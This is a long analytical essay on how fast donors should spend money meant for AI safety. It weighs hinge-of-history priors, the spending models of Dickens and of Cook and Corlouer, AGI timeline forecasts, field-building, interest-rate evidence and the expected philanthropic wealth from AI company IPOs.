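A donor choosing when to spend only needs to compare now with the times her money could reach, so she can ignore most of the million centuries. She cannot send money to the past, and if a fund has a 1% chance of being lost each year, it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

Suppose she can spend now or invest for a century, and that her money does good only if she spends it in the century of the hinge. At a 5% return and a 1% yearly risk of loss, the fund grows 48-fold in expectation. Spending now is therefore better if

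chance that the hinge is this century > 48 × chance that it is the next

The uniform prior gives this century and the next each a 1 in a million chance of being the hinge of history, while Ord's gives them roughly 5% and 4%. Neither prior alone favours spending now. To change that, the evidence has to favour this century over the next by a factor of about 48 with the uniform prior and 44 with Ord's, or about 11 if the return is 3.5%. The choice of prior therefore makes little difference to whether to save for a century, even though the two differ enormously on whether this is the hinge of history. Favouring spending now over a longer wait takes stronger evidence, about 2,300 to 1 for two centuries at 5%, if returns hold up for that long.

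MacAskill finds a weaker claim of this kind, limited to the next thousand years, "much more plausible". He still rejects it, because rapid growth and life on a single planet are reasons to expect influence during the next few centuries in general, and they barely distinguish this century from the next. To justify spending now, a donor needs evidence specific to the present.

### MacAskill's change of view

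By 2025 MacAskill believed he had such evidence. In an interview that year with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had based his earlier argument on what he called the outside view, which assumes that broad trends will continue and that no period is likely to be special. Since then he had informally compared its predictions with those of people who reason from how things work in detail, and those people had kept being right. His examples were the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival date of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

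This matters because his 2020 argument relied on people being bad at judging how important new developments are. But he wished he had tracked his record more formally, and a few remembered successes are weak evidence without a count of the failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, did not share his views on AI.

His other reasons are about AI itself. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development, and computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were growing very fast. He also argued that the next five to ten years should bring unusually rapid progress because investment in AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This last argument is a better reply to his own earlier objection than the track record is,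 because it gives a reason to expect more from the coming decade than from a later one.

### If AI arrives within decades

A donor who finds this convincing has little reason to save for a century, because the hinge will probably have passed by then. She may still have reason to save for ten or twenty years. With a 5% return and a 1% yearly risk of loss, spending a dollar now is better only if it does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent in ten years, or 2.2 times as much as one spent in twenty. The uniform prior is not useful for judging differences that small.

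The argument from knowledge also applies over these shorter periods. Shlegeris quotes an article in which Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another danger, or another part of the same problem, mattered more. Shlegeris concludes that donors should put more effort into building a field of researchers who can do good work in the years just before AGI. He distinguishes this from saving money for billions of years with no specific use in mind.

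Some preparation cannot wait even that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people cannot leave every problem, such as new weapons or AI-enabled autocracy, to future AI systems. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also wants people to prepare now, with a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. MacAskill is still interested in saving, despite his change of view. In July 2026, Forethought, the research group where he works, released a discussion between him and Tom Davidson on whether large donors should save for the intelligence explosion.

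## When should money meant for AI safety be spent?

A donor who has chosen to fund AI safety still has to decide when to give. The break-even condition compares steady yearly rates, but for safety research *c*, the rising cost of doing good, jumps to infinity the day somebody builds an AGI that nobody can correct. Nobody knows when that day will come, and any money still in the fund then will buy no safety.

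### An unknown deadline

If the chance of that jump is the same every year, a donor should give now if the median arrival date is closer than the date by which her fund would double. At a 5% return, the break-even chance of about 4.8% a year puts the median arrival date 14 years away, which is also how long money takes to double. The two periods match at any rate of return. Doubling takes about 10 years at 7% and 20 years at 3.5%.

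This rule has her give everything or nothing, because it treats every dollar of research as equally useful. Suppose instead that she has $100 million and can spend it at only two times, today or in ten years, when each dollar will have grown to $1.63. There is a probability *q* that AGI arrives in between. If it does, only the research she paid for today counts. If it arrives later, both rounds count. Let the value of research grow with the square root of total spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. If she spends *x* million today, her expected result is

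*q* × √*x* + (1 − *q*) × √(*x* + 1.63 × (100 − *x*))

The last column of the table shows the *x* that makes this largest.

| Chance that AGI arrives within ten years | Best spending today, if every dollar does equal good | Best spending today, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | $5 million |
| 20% | nothing | $23 million |
| 30% | nothing | $59 million |
| 40% | $100 million | $100 million |

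Even a small chance of early AGI justifies spending some money now, because the first few million do the most good and would otherwise still be unspent if AGI came early. But the donor keeps more than half of the money invested until that chance reaches about 28%.

In most real forecasts, the chance each year starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. The best plan may therefore be to save at first, spend faster as the likely dates approach, and slow down again if they pass.

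### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens found this pattern in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which treats everyone who funds AI safety as one donor. The donor starts with a fixed sum, decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if the donor hasn't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives; otherwise, any remaining money can go to other good causes.

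The model has six inputs. They are the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for each of the two unknowns, the arrival date and the amount of research needed. Dickens gave both unknowns a log-normal distribution, in which a value of twice the median is as likely as a value of half the median. It has a long tail of late dates, so the longer AGI fails to appear, the longer the donor should expect to go on waiting. The best schedule maximises the sum, over every decade *t*, of

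P(AGI arrives in *t*) × P(research bought by *t* is enough) × log(capital left at *t*)

The logarithm means that each doubling of the leftover capital adds the same amount of value.

| Median arrival date | Best spending schedule |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year in the decades near the median |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

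The 2050 date came from surveys of AI researchers. Even spending at the 3% peak is patient, because a fund that spends 30% of its capital at the start of a decade and earns 5% a year on the rest ends the decade 14% larger.

These rates are low largely because the donor values the money left over. In an earlier draft Dickens gave it no value, and the best schedule was then to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. He changed this because a donor who can buy only one thing will obviously buy a lot of it. That worry is reasonable, but it applies less to money already set aside for AI safety.

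Donors therefore have to judge whether money will be of any use after AGI, and this is one of their main judgments. In a 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Tristan Cook guessed that it most likely won't be, which favours giving faster. Another commenter argued that AGI may go well for humans but not for animals, so money saved to help animals could still matter.

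Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which makes saving look better than it is. He thought the model was wrong in many ways but that it supported the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. He thought it more than 50% likely that donors focused on the long-run future were spending too slowly.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

A more detailed model came from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and can buy two things with it. One is research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. The other is influence over the people who build AGI, through personal contacts or through policy. With their preferred inputs, money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change over time like this:

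*M*′ = *rM* − *a* − *b*

*R*′ = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *k* × *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Here *a* and *b* are the yearly spending on research and influence, and *k* falls as other people compete for influence over AI. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget in one year produces only 23% more new research, so crash programmes are inefficient. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence halves in under three years if the funder stops paying for it, partly because the developers the funder knows may fall behind others.

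Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears certainty. The funder maximises

∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that AGI arrives at time *t* and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it does. The last factor takes off 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

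Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, to find a spending schedule instead of a single number. On the best schedule, moving a dollar between research and influence, or from one year to another, would not improve the result. They searched for this schedule by computer and warned that the search does not always find it. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

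| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

"Easy" means a 25% chance that an AGI built in 2022 would have gone well, "medium" means 10%, and "hard" means 4%. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the two later dates in the hard column, all between 5% and 9%.

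If AI safety is harder, a funder should spend faster if it expects AGI soon, but more slowly if it expects AGI decades from now. The S-shaped curve probably explains why. When safety is hard, a little more preparedness hardly raises the chance of success, so a funder with decades to spare does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder who expects AGI in 2030 doesn't have time to save and has to spend quickly.

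Cook and Corlouer compared these rates with what funders were spending, which they put at 3% a year at most. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had about $17.8 billion and spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its money was meant for AI, so it was spending at most a little under 3% of that share a year. If the share was smaller than a sixth, the rate was higher.

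Following the best schedule helped less than one would expect from the difference in rates. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it raised the chance of success by 39% with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, by 15% with a 2040 median, and by under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement would raise a 30% chance to 34.5%. The best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment growth.

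The size of the fund mattered more. The discounted chance of success was 9% with a starting fund of $400 million, 32% with $4 billion, and 67% with $40 billion. A richer funder should also spend a larger share, because it can reach the steep part of the curve sooner.

### The warning period and Trammell's criticisms

The model can include a "fire alarm", a moment shortly before AGI when the funder learns exactly how long is left. The result improves by 36% in a version where the funder then spends 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% in one where it spends 20% over a year. Surprisingly, expecting a warning also makes it better to spend faster beforehand.

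Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part. The relative value of spending before and after the alarm depends on whether the model measures money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so switching from millions to dollars multiplies the first result by 63 and the second by 2. This makes spending before the alarm look about thirty times better relative to spending after it. Trammell thought the errors were large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. Cook replied that the main results left out the alarm, but in a later comment he called the alarm part "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results.

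Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. He thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, if AI companies don't react to that person's decisions. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, as in his own model of patient and impatient funders. Cook thought AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. This is more plausible for a few large foundations that talk to each other than for thousands of individuals, and a small donor should first find out what the large foundations plan to do.

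Cook and Corlouer considered the treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness. If universities and companies do a lot of safety work with their own money, when the funder spends matters much less. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending delays AGI, or speeds it up by drawing attention to it.

Cook's model has about forty adjustable inputs, and he said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he tested how much this mattered by drawing nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. The best constant spending rate was then only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, it was best to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures are preliminary and include spending after the alarm, so the mistake may affect them. Still, a funder in 2022 who accounted for her uncertainty had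 much weaker reasons to spend 30% a year than the main table suggests.

### What the inputs look like in 2026

Both models are now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer attributed $32.3 billion to effective altruism, but more than half of it disappeared within weeks. That $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Their assumption of 20% annual growth in funds relied on the same total. Without his fortune, growth since 2015 comes to 6% or 7% a year. They had found that slower growth lowers the best spending rate but still leaves it above the 3% that funders were spending.

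Forecast arrival dates for general AI have moved the other way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports an early 2026 forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, of when somebody will first announce a general AI system.

| Metaculus forecast in | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2030 | 2040 | 2072 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | not given |
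| July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The shortest scenario in Cook and Corlouer's model put the median eight years ahead, and the shortest in Dickens's put it ten years ahead. The forecasters' July 2026 median was a little over four years away, so neither model covers the case they now consider most likely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's next update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80% by 2035. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a donor who expects governments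 to slow it down should use later dates.

In *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Alexander's threshold for giving now was a 71% chance that the world would end or outgrow charity by about 2063. Metaculus forecasters give a higher chance than that to AGI by 2036, and Halstead gives a higher chance to the automated coder. But AGI could arrive without ending the world or the need for charity. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2063, the threshold is met only if its arrival would have at least a 79% chance of ending one or the other. The arrival date matters more directly for a donor to AI safety, because most of the research has to be done before AGI arrives.

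In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) built a simpler model to decide how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. He explains that early gifts have more time to produce further benefits, while later gifts are better informed. Since he couldn't tell which mattered more, he wanted to give equal amounts every year until the singularity, after which he assumes his money won't matter.

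If he knew AGI was five years away, he would give 20% of the original fund each year, and if it was ten years away, 10%. If both dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half of the money, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. With a full range of possible dates, the share to give in year *T* is the sum of

P(AGI arrives in year *t*) / *t*

over every year *t* from *T* onwards. With a median of seven years, Dickens gets about 20% of the original fund in the first year and less in each later year. The rate is inversely proportional to the timeline, so a median of four years would raise it to about 35%, and a median of ten years would lower it to about 14%.

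Dickens's earlier model gave 5% for the same ten-year median. The results probably differ mainly because money left over after AGI had value in the earlier model but has none in the new one. The new model leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects returns of 5% a year after inflation and says that including them would hardly change the result, but some donors expect far more from shares in AI companies. The new model also assumes that spreading gifts evenly is best, instead of deriving this from how research works.

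### What money cannot buy later

Some work loses most of its value if it starts late, while other work is easy to do too early. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives one general reason to wait, nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so early researchers may solve the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway.

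But Ord also gave several reasons to start early. Changing a field's direction is worth more before people have spent years going the wrong way, and a person or organisation that gains a skill early can use it for longer. Recruiting people early is better still if they go on to recruit others. He guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that helped the field grow or improved its direction might be worth ten times as much. Money invested at 5% grows only 3.4-fold in 25 years, roughly the time Ord thought was left. The kind of work a donor funds can therefore matter much more than the interest she gives up.

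Early field-building works like an investment with an unusually high return. If a grant adds people to a field that grows by 20% a year, and they contribute to that growth, the number of people added increases sixfold in ten years, while a fund earning 5% grows 1.6-fold. Dickens tried his first model with labour in place of money, assuming that capacity-building had a 20% return and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into direct research. Ord warned that such growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and that a movement growing too quickly can lose its values or collapse.

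One of Ord's readers objected that a movement needs interesting research at its center to attract researchers, because talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had already accepted part of this, noting that early research can win academic respect and show which dangers are real. So some direct research was worth funding in 2014 even if its results soon went out of date.

Ord recommended about a decade of preparation, followed by decades of research on specific risks. The first decade is over, and if the current forecasts are right, there will not be time for most of the decades of research. The Effective Altruism Forum revived his essay in January 2026 and asked whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research. One reader thought it should have, because the field still had too few talented and powerful people for the biggest problems. A donor can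 still pay to train researchers, but a programme for schoolchildren is unlikely to produce any by 2030.

Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. Ord was less sure about this than about his other reasons, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts much more weight on it in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. He argues that ten times as many people cannot do most things ten times as fast, and that working out the basic concepts of a problem may take years however much money is available. Persuading others, building tools and training new staff takes further years. Early results can also steer developers towards safer designs. If researchers discover late that the whole approach is wrong, they may not have time to start again.

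The Metaculus forecast implies that a four-year research programme starting in December 2026 has roughly an even chance of finishing before AGI. If it starts two years later, the chance falls to a little under 40%. A larger budget improves that chance only if the programme can use it to go faster.

Byrnes was answering people who think that safety research done close to the arrival of AGI will be worth much more than research done now. They have a good case, because researchers will then have systems close to AGI to study, and Byrnes agrees that some work, such as checking an AGI's code for mistakes, cannot happen any earlier. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a stronger version, in which most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time" and present work is marginal. It suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but admits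 that the view has some logic if AI systems will do most of the research.

*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that researchers could postpone some large engineering projects until AI agents can carry them out, but start building automated research systems now, since fitting new tools into real work takes time. A donor could similarly pay now for training, basic concepts and tools, which are slow to produce, and keep some money for experiments that need more advanced AI.

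### Should donors plan for early or late arrival?

How much good a grant does can depend heavily on when AGI arrives. Cotton-Barratt argued that donors were neglecting the possibility of early AGI because it seemed unlikely. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra piece of work adds more.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work for AI that arrives within twenty years with work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem grows with the logarithm of the total work on it, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were as follows:

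- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people could see that problem more clearly.
- The late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work for early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely. In a second model, present work attracts future work, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought the late problem had received three times as much as the early one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours work for late arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

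His dividing line falls in 2035. The chance of arrival before then is now roughly 70% on the Metaculus forecast, which makes early arrival 2.3 times as likely as late arrival instead of 0.22 times. If nothing else changed, the first model would favour early arrival by 35 to 1 and the second by 7 to 1. The other guesses would have to change a great deal to reverse that result, though they have surely changed somewhat, because many more people now work on the systems most likely to lead to early AGI.

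Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues the opposite for donors. "Leverage" here means how much good someone's resources can do if AGI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. The paper considers full automation of AI research at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It measures the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without one.

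Its two writers, Mia and Will, each estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities. For 2035, Mia put the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power at 80%, of avoiding other catastrophes at 96%, of giving power to people with good enough values at 65%, and of avoiding later moral or political failures at 55%. The product is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for 2027. Will's products were much lower, at 0.068 for 2035 and 0.044 for 2027. By these estimates, a future without a takeover is about 30% to 50% more valuable if the transition happens in 2035 rather than 2027. Very rapid progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power in a 2027 transition, while by 2045 authoritarian governments are likely to have more control over AI.

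Preparing for 2027 still has higher leverage for anyone who could reduce the takeover risk at least one and a half times as much in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks this may be true of experienced researchers who can start immediately. It doubts that it is true of funders, because new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. With more time, new organisations can grow, researchers can finish their training, and donors may be able to pay for AI labour. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

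The writers admit that many of their probabilities are guesses, and that on another day they might have judged the future more valuable after a 2027 transition. The argument about absorbing money is stronger than the estimates, but it applies mostly to very large sums, because a donor with $100,000 only needs to find one good project that is short of money.

A donor who plans for AGI in 2035 also doesn't have to wait until the 2030s to give. Forethought points out that some work aimed at later dates loses value if it is postponed. Its examples include building up AI safety research in China and supporting politicians early in their careers, both of which take years to produce results. Planning for a later AGI can therefore be a reason to fund slower projects now instead of keeping the money invested.

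Large donors still get very different advice about how fast to spend. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of her present budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August 2026 by Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, discusses that draft and recommends 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from that month to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is 9% to 15%. Both expect AI to advance quickly, but they disagree about whether money invested in AI will grow faster than the amount other donors have to give.

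## Do the large profits expected from AI make it better to wait?

MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress at Forethought, argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so that capabilities rise very fast, rather than before it. They made this case in a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think investments in AI could grow tenfold, or even a hundredfold, by the time donors need money most. At 5% a year after inflation, money takes 47 years to grow tenfold.

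Over a four-year wait, a tenfold gain would be a return of 78% a year, and a hundredfold gain 216%. The returns in Hanson's and Trammell's arguments are all far lower. A donor who expected to earn that much would need an extremely good reason to give today.

### Buying AI labour later

MacAskill and Davidson argue that money for AI safety can still be useful once AGI arrives. An intelligence explosion could last for months or years, and people would still have important decisions to make during it. Donors could also buy as much skilled work as they can pay for, which they cannot do now.

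Charities grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find and take time to train. An organisation with 20 people that doubles every year has 640 after five years, and few grow that fast. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, the same organisation could start thousands of copies in a day, provided it had the money and computing power.

AI companies have partly automated their own research and development. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI adds that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

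MacAskill and Davidson would direct some of this labour to work that makes the transition safer, such as defences against biological weapons, information security, and interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. They also mention neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics. They worry that only a small elite might have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, which suggests that donors could pay for wider access. They expect a period of unusually good bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

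Whether a charity could later buy AI labour at a bargain depends on the price of computing. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want all the computing power they could get for their own research, and a charity would have to bid against them. AI labour could therefore be expensive even if it were extremely productive.

MacAskill says the whole argument might fail if philanthropy can grow only as fast as people learn from trying things in the real world. A programme that needs three rounds of six-month trials takes eighteen months, however many AI analysts study the results. This limit matters more for biodefence, where people have to build and test equipment, than for population ethics. He and Davidson also worry that too much money could attract grifters or distort the field, and that a richer world might offer donors worse opportunities.

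They don't want donors to stop giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying the good opportunities available now might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks that spending to prepare donors to give more, and faster, at the crucial time will often be better than either ordinary donations or investment.

### Do markets underprice AI?

MacAskill and Davidson think financial markets have not priced in the returns they expect. A Manifund reader found this hard to believe and suggested that anyone who could get such returns so easily should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm.

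Long-term interest rates are evidence of what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, as the Ramsey rule implies, and people who expect to die soon have no reason to save, so in either case borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Since long-term real rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years. They preferred interest rates to share prices as evidence because AI could raise companies' profits and still lower their share prices if interest rates rose enough.

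Later evidence also suggests that bond investors were not preparing for a transformation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen.

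But low rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the real interest rate will be 2% for the next thirty years if nothing dramatic happens, and will jump to 20% after five years if AI transforms the economy. The price of a thirty-year bond is an average over both cases:

| Chance of a transformation in five years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
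| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |

Even a 50% chance of a transformation raises the long-term rate by only 2.3 percentage points, because the bond keeps its value in the other half of cases. Central banks and government borrowing can move rates by that much for reasons unrelated to AI. So a real rate of 2% or 3% shows that investors do not consider a transformation nearly certain, but they could still give it a one in five chance.

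Experts also disagree within that range. In a November 2026 discussion between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If high returns on AI investments depend on such an explosion, a donor who agrees with Kokotajlo should expect much higher returns than one who agrees with Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so waiting for it would also take a long time.

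A donor to AI safety may gain by investing first even if the market prices AI shares correctly. Imagine an investment that costs $1 and pays $10 if an intelligence explosion happens by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If the chance is 10%, an ordinary buyer breaks even on average. But suppose the safety research the donor funds also matters only if the explosion happens. She can fund $1 of research beforehand or $10 of research during the explosion. The 10% chance applies equally to both, so it cancels out of the comparison. AI shares could similarly act as insurance, giving her more money if the danger arrives.

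Real shares are much less reliable insurance. The company she picks may lose to a competitor, or a government may take it over during the explosion, and then she gets nothing in the case she was insuring against. She also has to receive the $10 early enough to spend it.

### What would the fortune buy?

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A hundredfold rise would make it worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. That could happen only if the world economy had grown far larger, and a dollar might then do much less good.

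Aid is the clearest example. If a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and a fund grows tenfold while the people it was meant to help also become ten times richer, then giving the money later does about as much good as giving it today. Waiting does more good only if the fund grows faster than the recipients get richer.

Research could be different, because AI might make it much cheaper. If an hour of expert work fell from $200 to $2 while the fund grew tenfold, the fund could buy a thousand times as many hours. If returns diminish as before, so that four times the work does twice as much good, those hours would do about 32 times as much good. But everyone else could buy cheap research too, including the people whose plans the donor wants to stop.

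The fund also needs legal protection. MacAskill and Davidson expect the patent system to stop making sense when intellectual work is abundant. A society that rewrites its patent laws might also rewrite its laws on who owns AI companies, especially if those companies become more powerful than most governments. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions a more immediate version of this danger, in which the American government shuts down Anthropic to favour a competitor.

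Austin Chen also asked people who know the field how likely leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. A 10% chance of an 80% fall lowers the expected value of a holding by 8%, which is small compared with a possible tenfold gain. The risk of losing the whole fund would have to reach 90% to cancel that gain.

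So the risk of losing the money probably doesn't settle whether to wait. A more serious problem is that each dollar may do far less good by the time the saver spends it, because so many other people will be spending too.

Some savers will also change their minds about giving. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could bind themselves by irrevocably transferring their money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in a follow-up episode, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), that wealthy donors should consider letting other people decide how to give away much of their money. Delegating protects the money from changes in the donor's values, but she must then rely on the judgement of people working in a future that nobody can now describe.

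### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment Pollard values at $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same price.

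The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it granted only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grantmaking has since sped up. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says that it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

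The following table shows how much of each fortune would go out by the end of 2029 if its owners gave 5%, as MacAskill suggests for a large donor, or 30% to 50%, as Manifund recommends:

| Source of money | Value | Given at 5% | Given at 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | $34–56 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | $3.8 billion | $23–38 billion |
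| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $8.4 billion | $50–84 billion |

At its recent pace, the OpenAI Foundation approves about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its stake. That is below even MacAskill's rate of about 1.5% a year.

Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety, and some of it may never arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The pledges also depend on share prices staying high. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

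Estimates of the total are still very large. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May 2026 that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger compared this with the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

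AI safety gets much less than that now. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people decide on AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon and possibly reach several billion.

### A bigger fund and a smaller share

Manifund's main objection to saving is that future donors already hold AI shares, so if a saver's investments grow tenfold, theirs will too. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until she has $10 billion, other donors might be giving $1 trillion a year, and she would provide about 1%.

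The tenfold growth does not affect the donor's share in this example. Without growth, she would have $1 billion, the others would give $100 billion a year, and her share would still be about 1%. Her share falls from 50% because many people who are not giving yet will have started.

Suppose, for a smaller case, that a donor has $10 million for AI safety and that everyone else spends $500 million a year on it. Her gift would raise this year's funding by 2%. If she invests in AI shares instead and they grow tenfold, she will have $100 million. What that adds depends on the other donors:

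| What other donors do | Their later spending on AI safety | What her $100 million adds |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same as now | $500 million a year | 20% |
| Direct a tenth of Berger's $40 billion to AI safety | $4 billion a year | 2.5% |
| The same, after their AI shares grow tenfold too | $40 billion a year | 0.25% |

She does best by waiting in the first case, and slightly better by waiting in the second. In the third, her share of the total is only an eighth of what it would be today.

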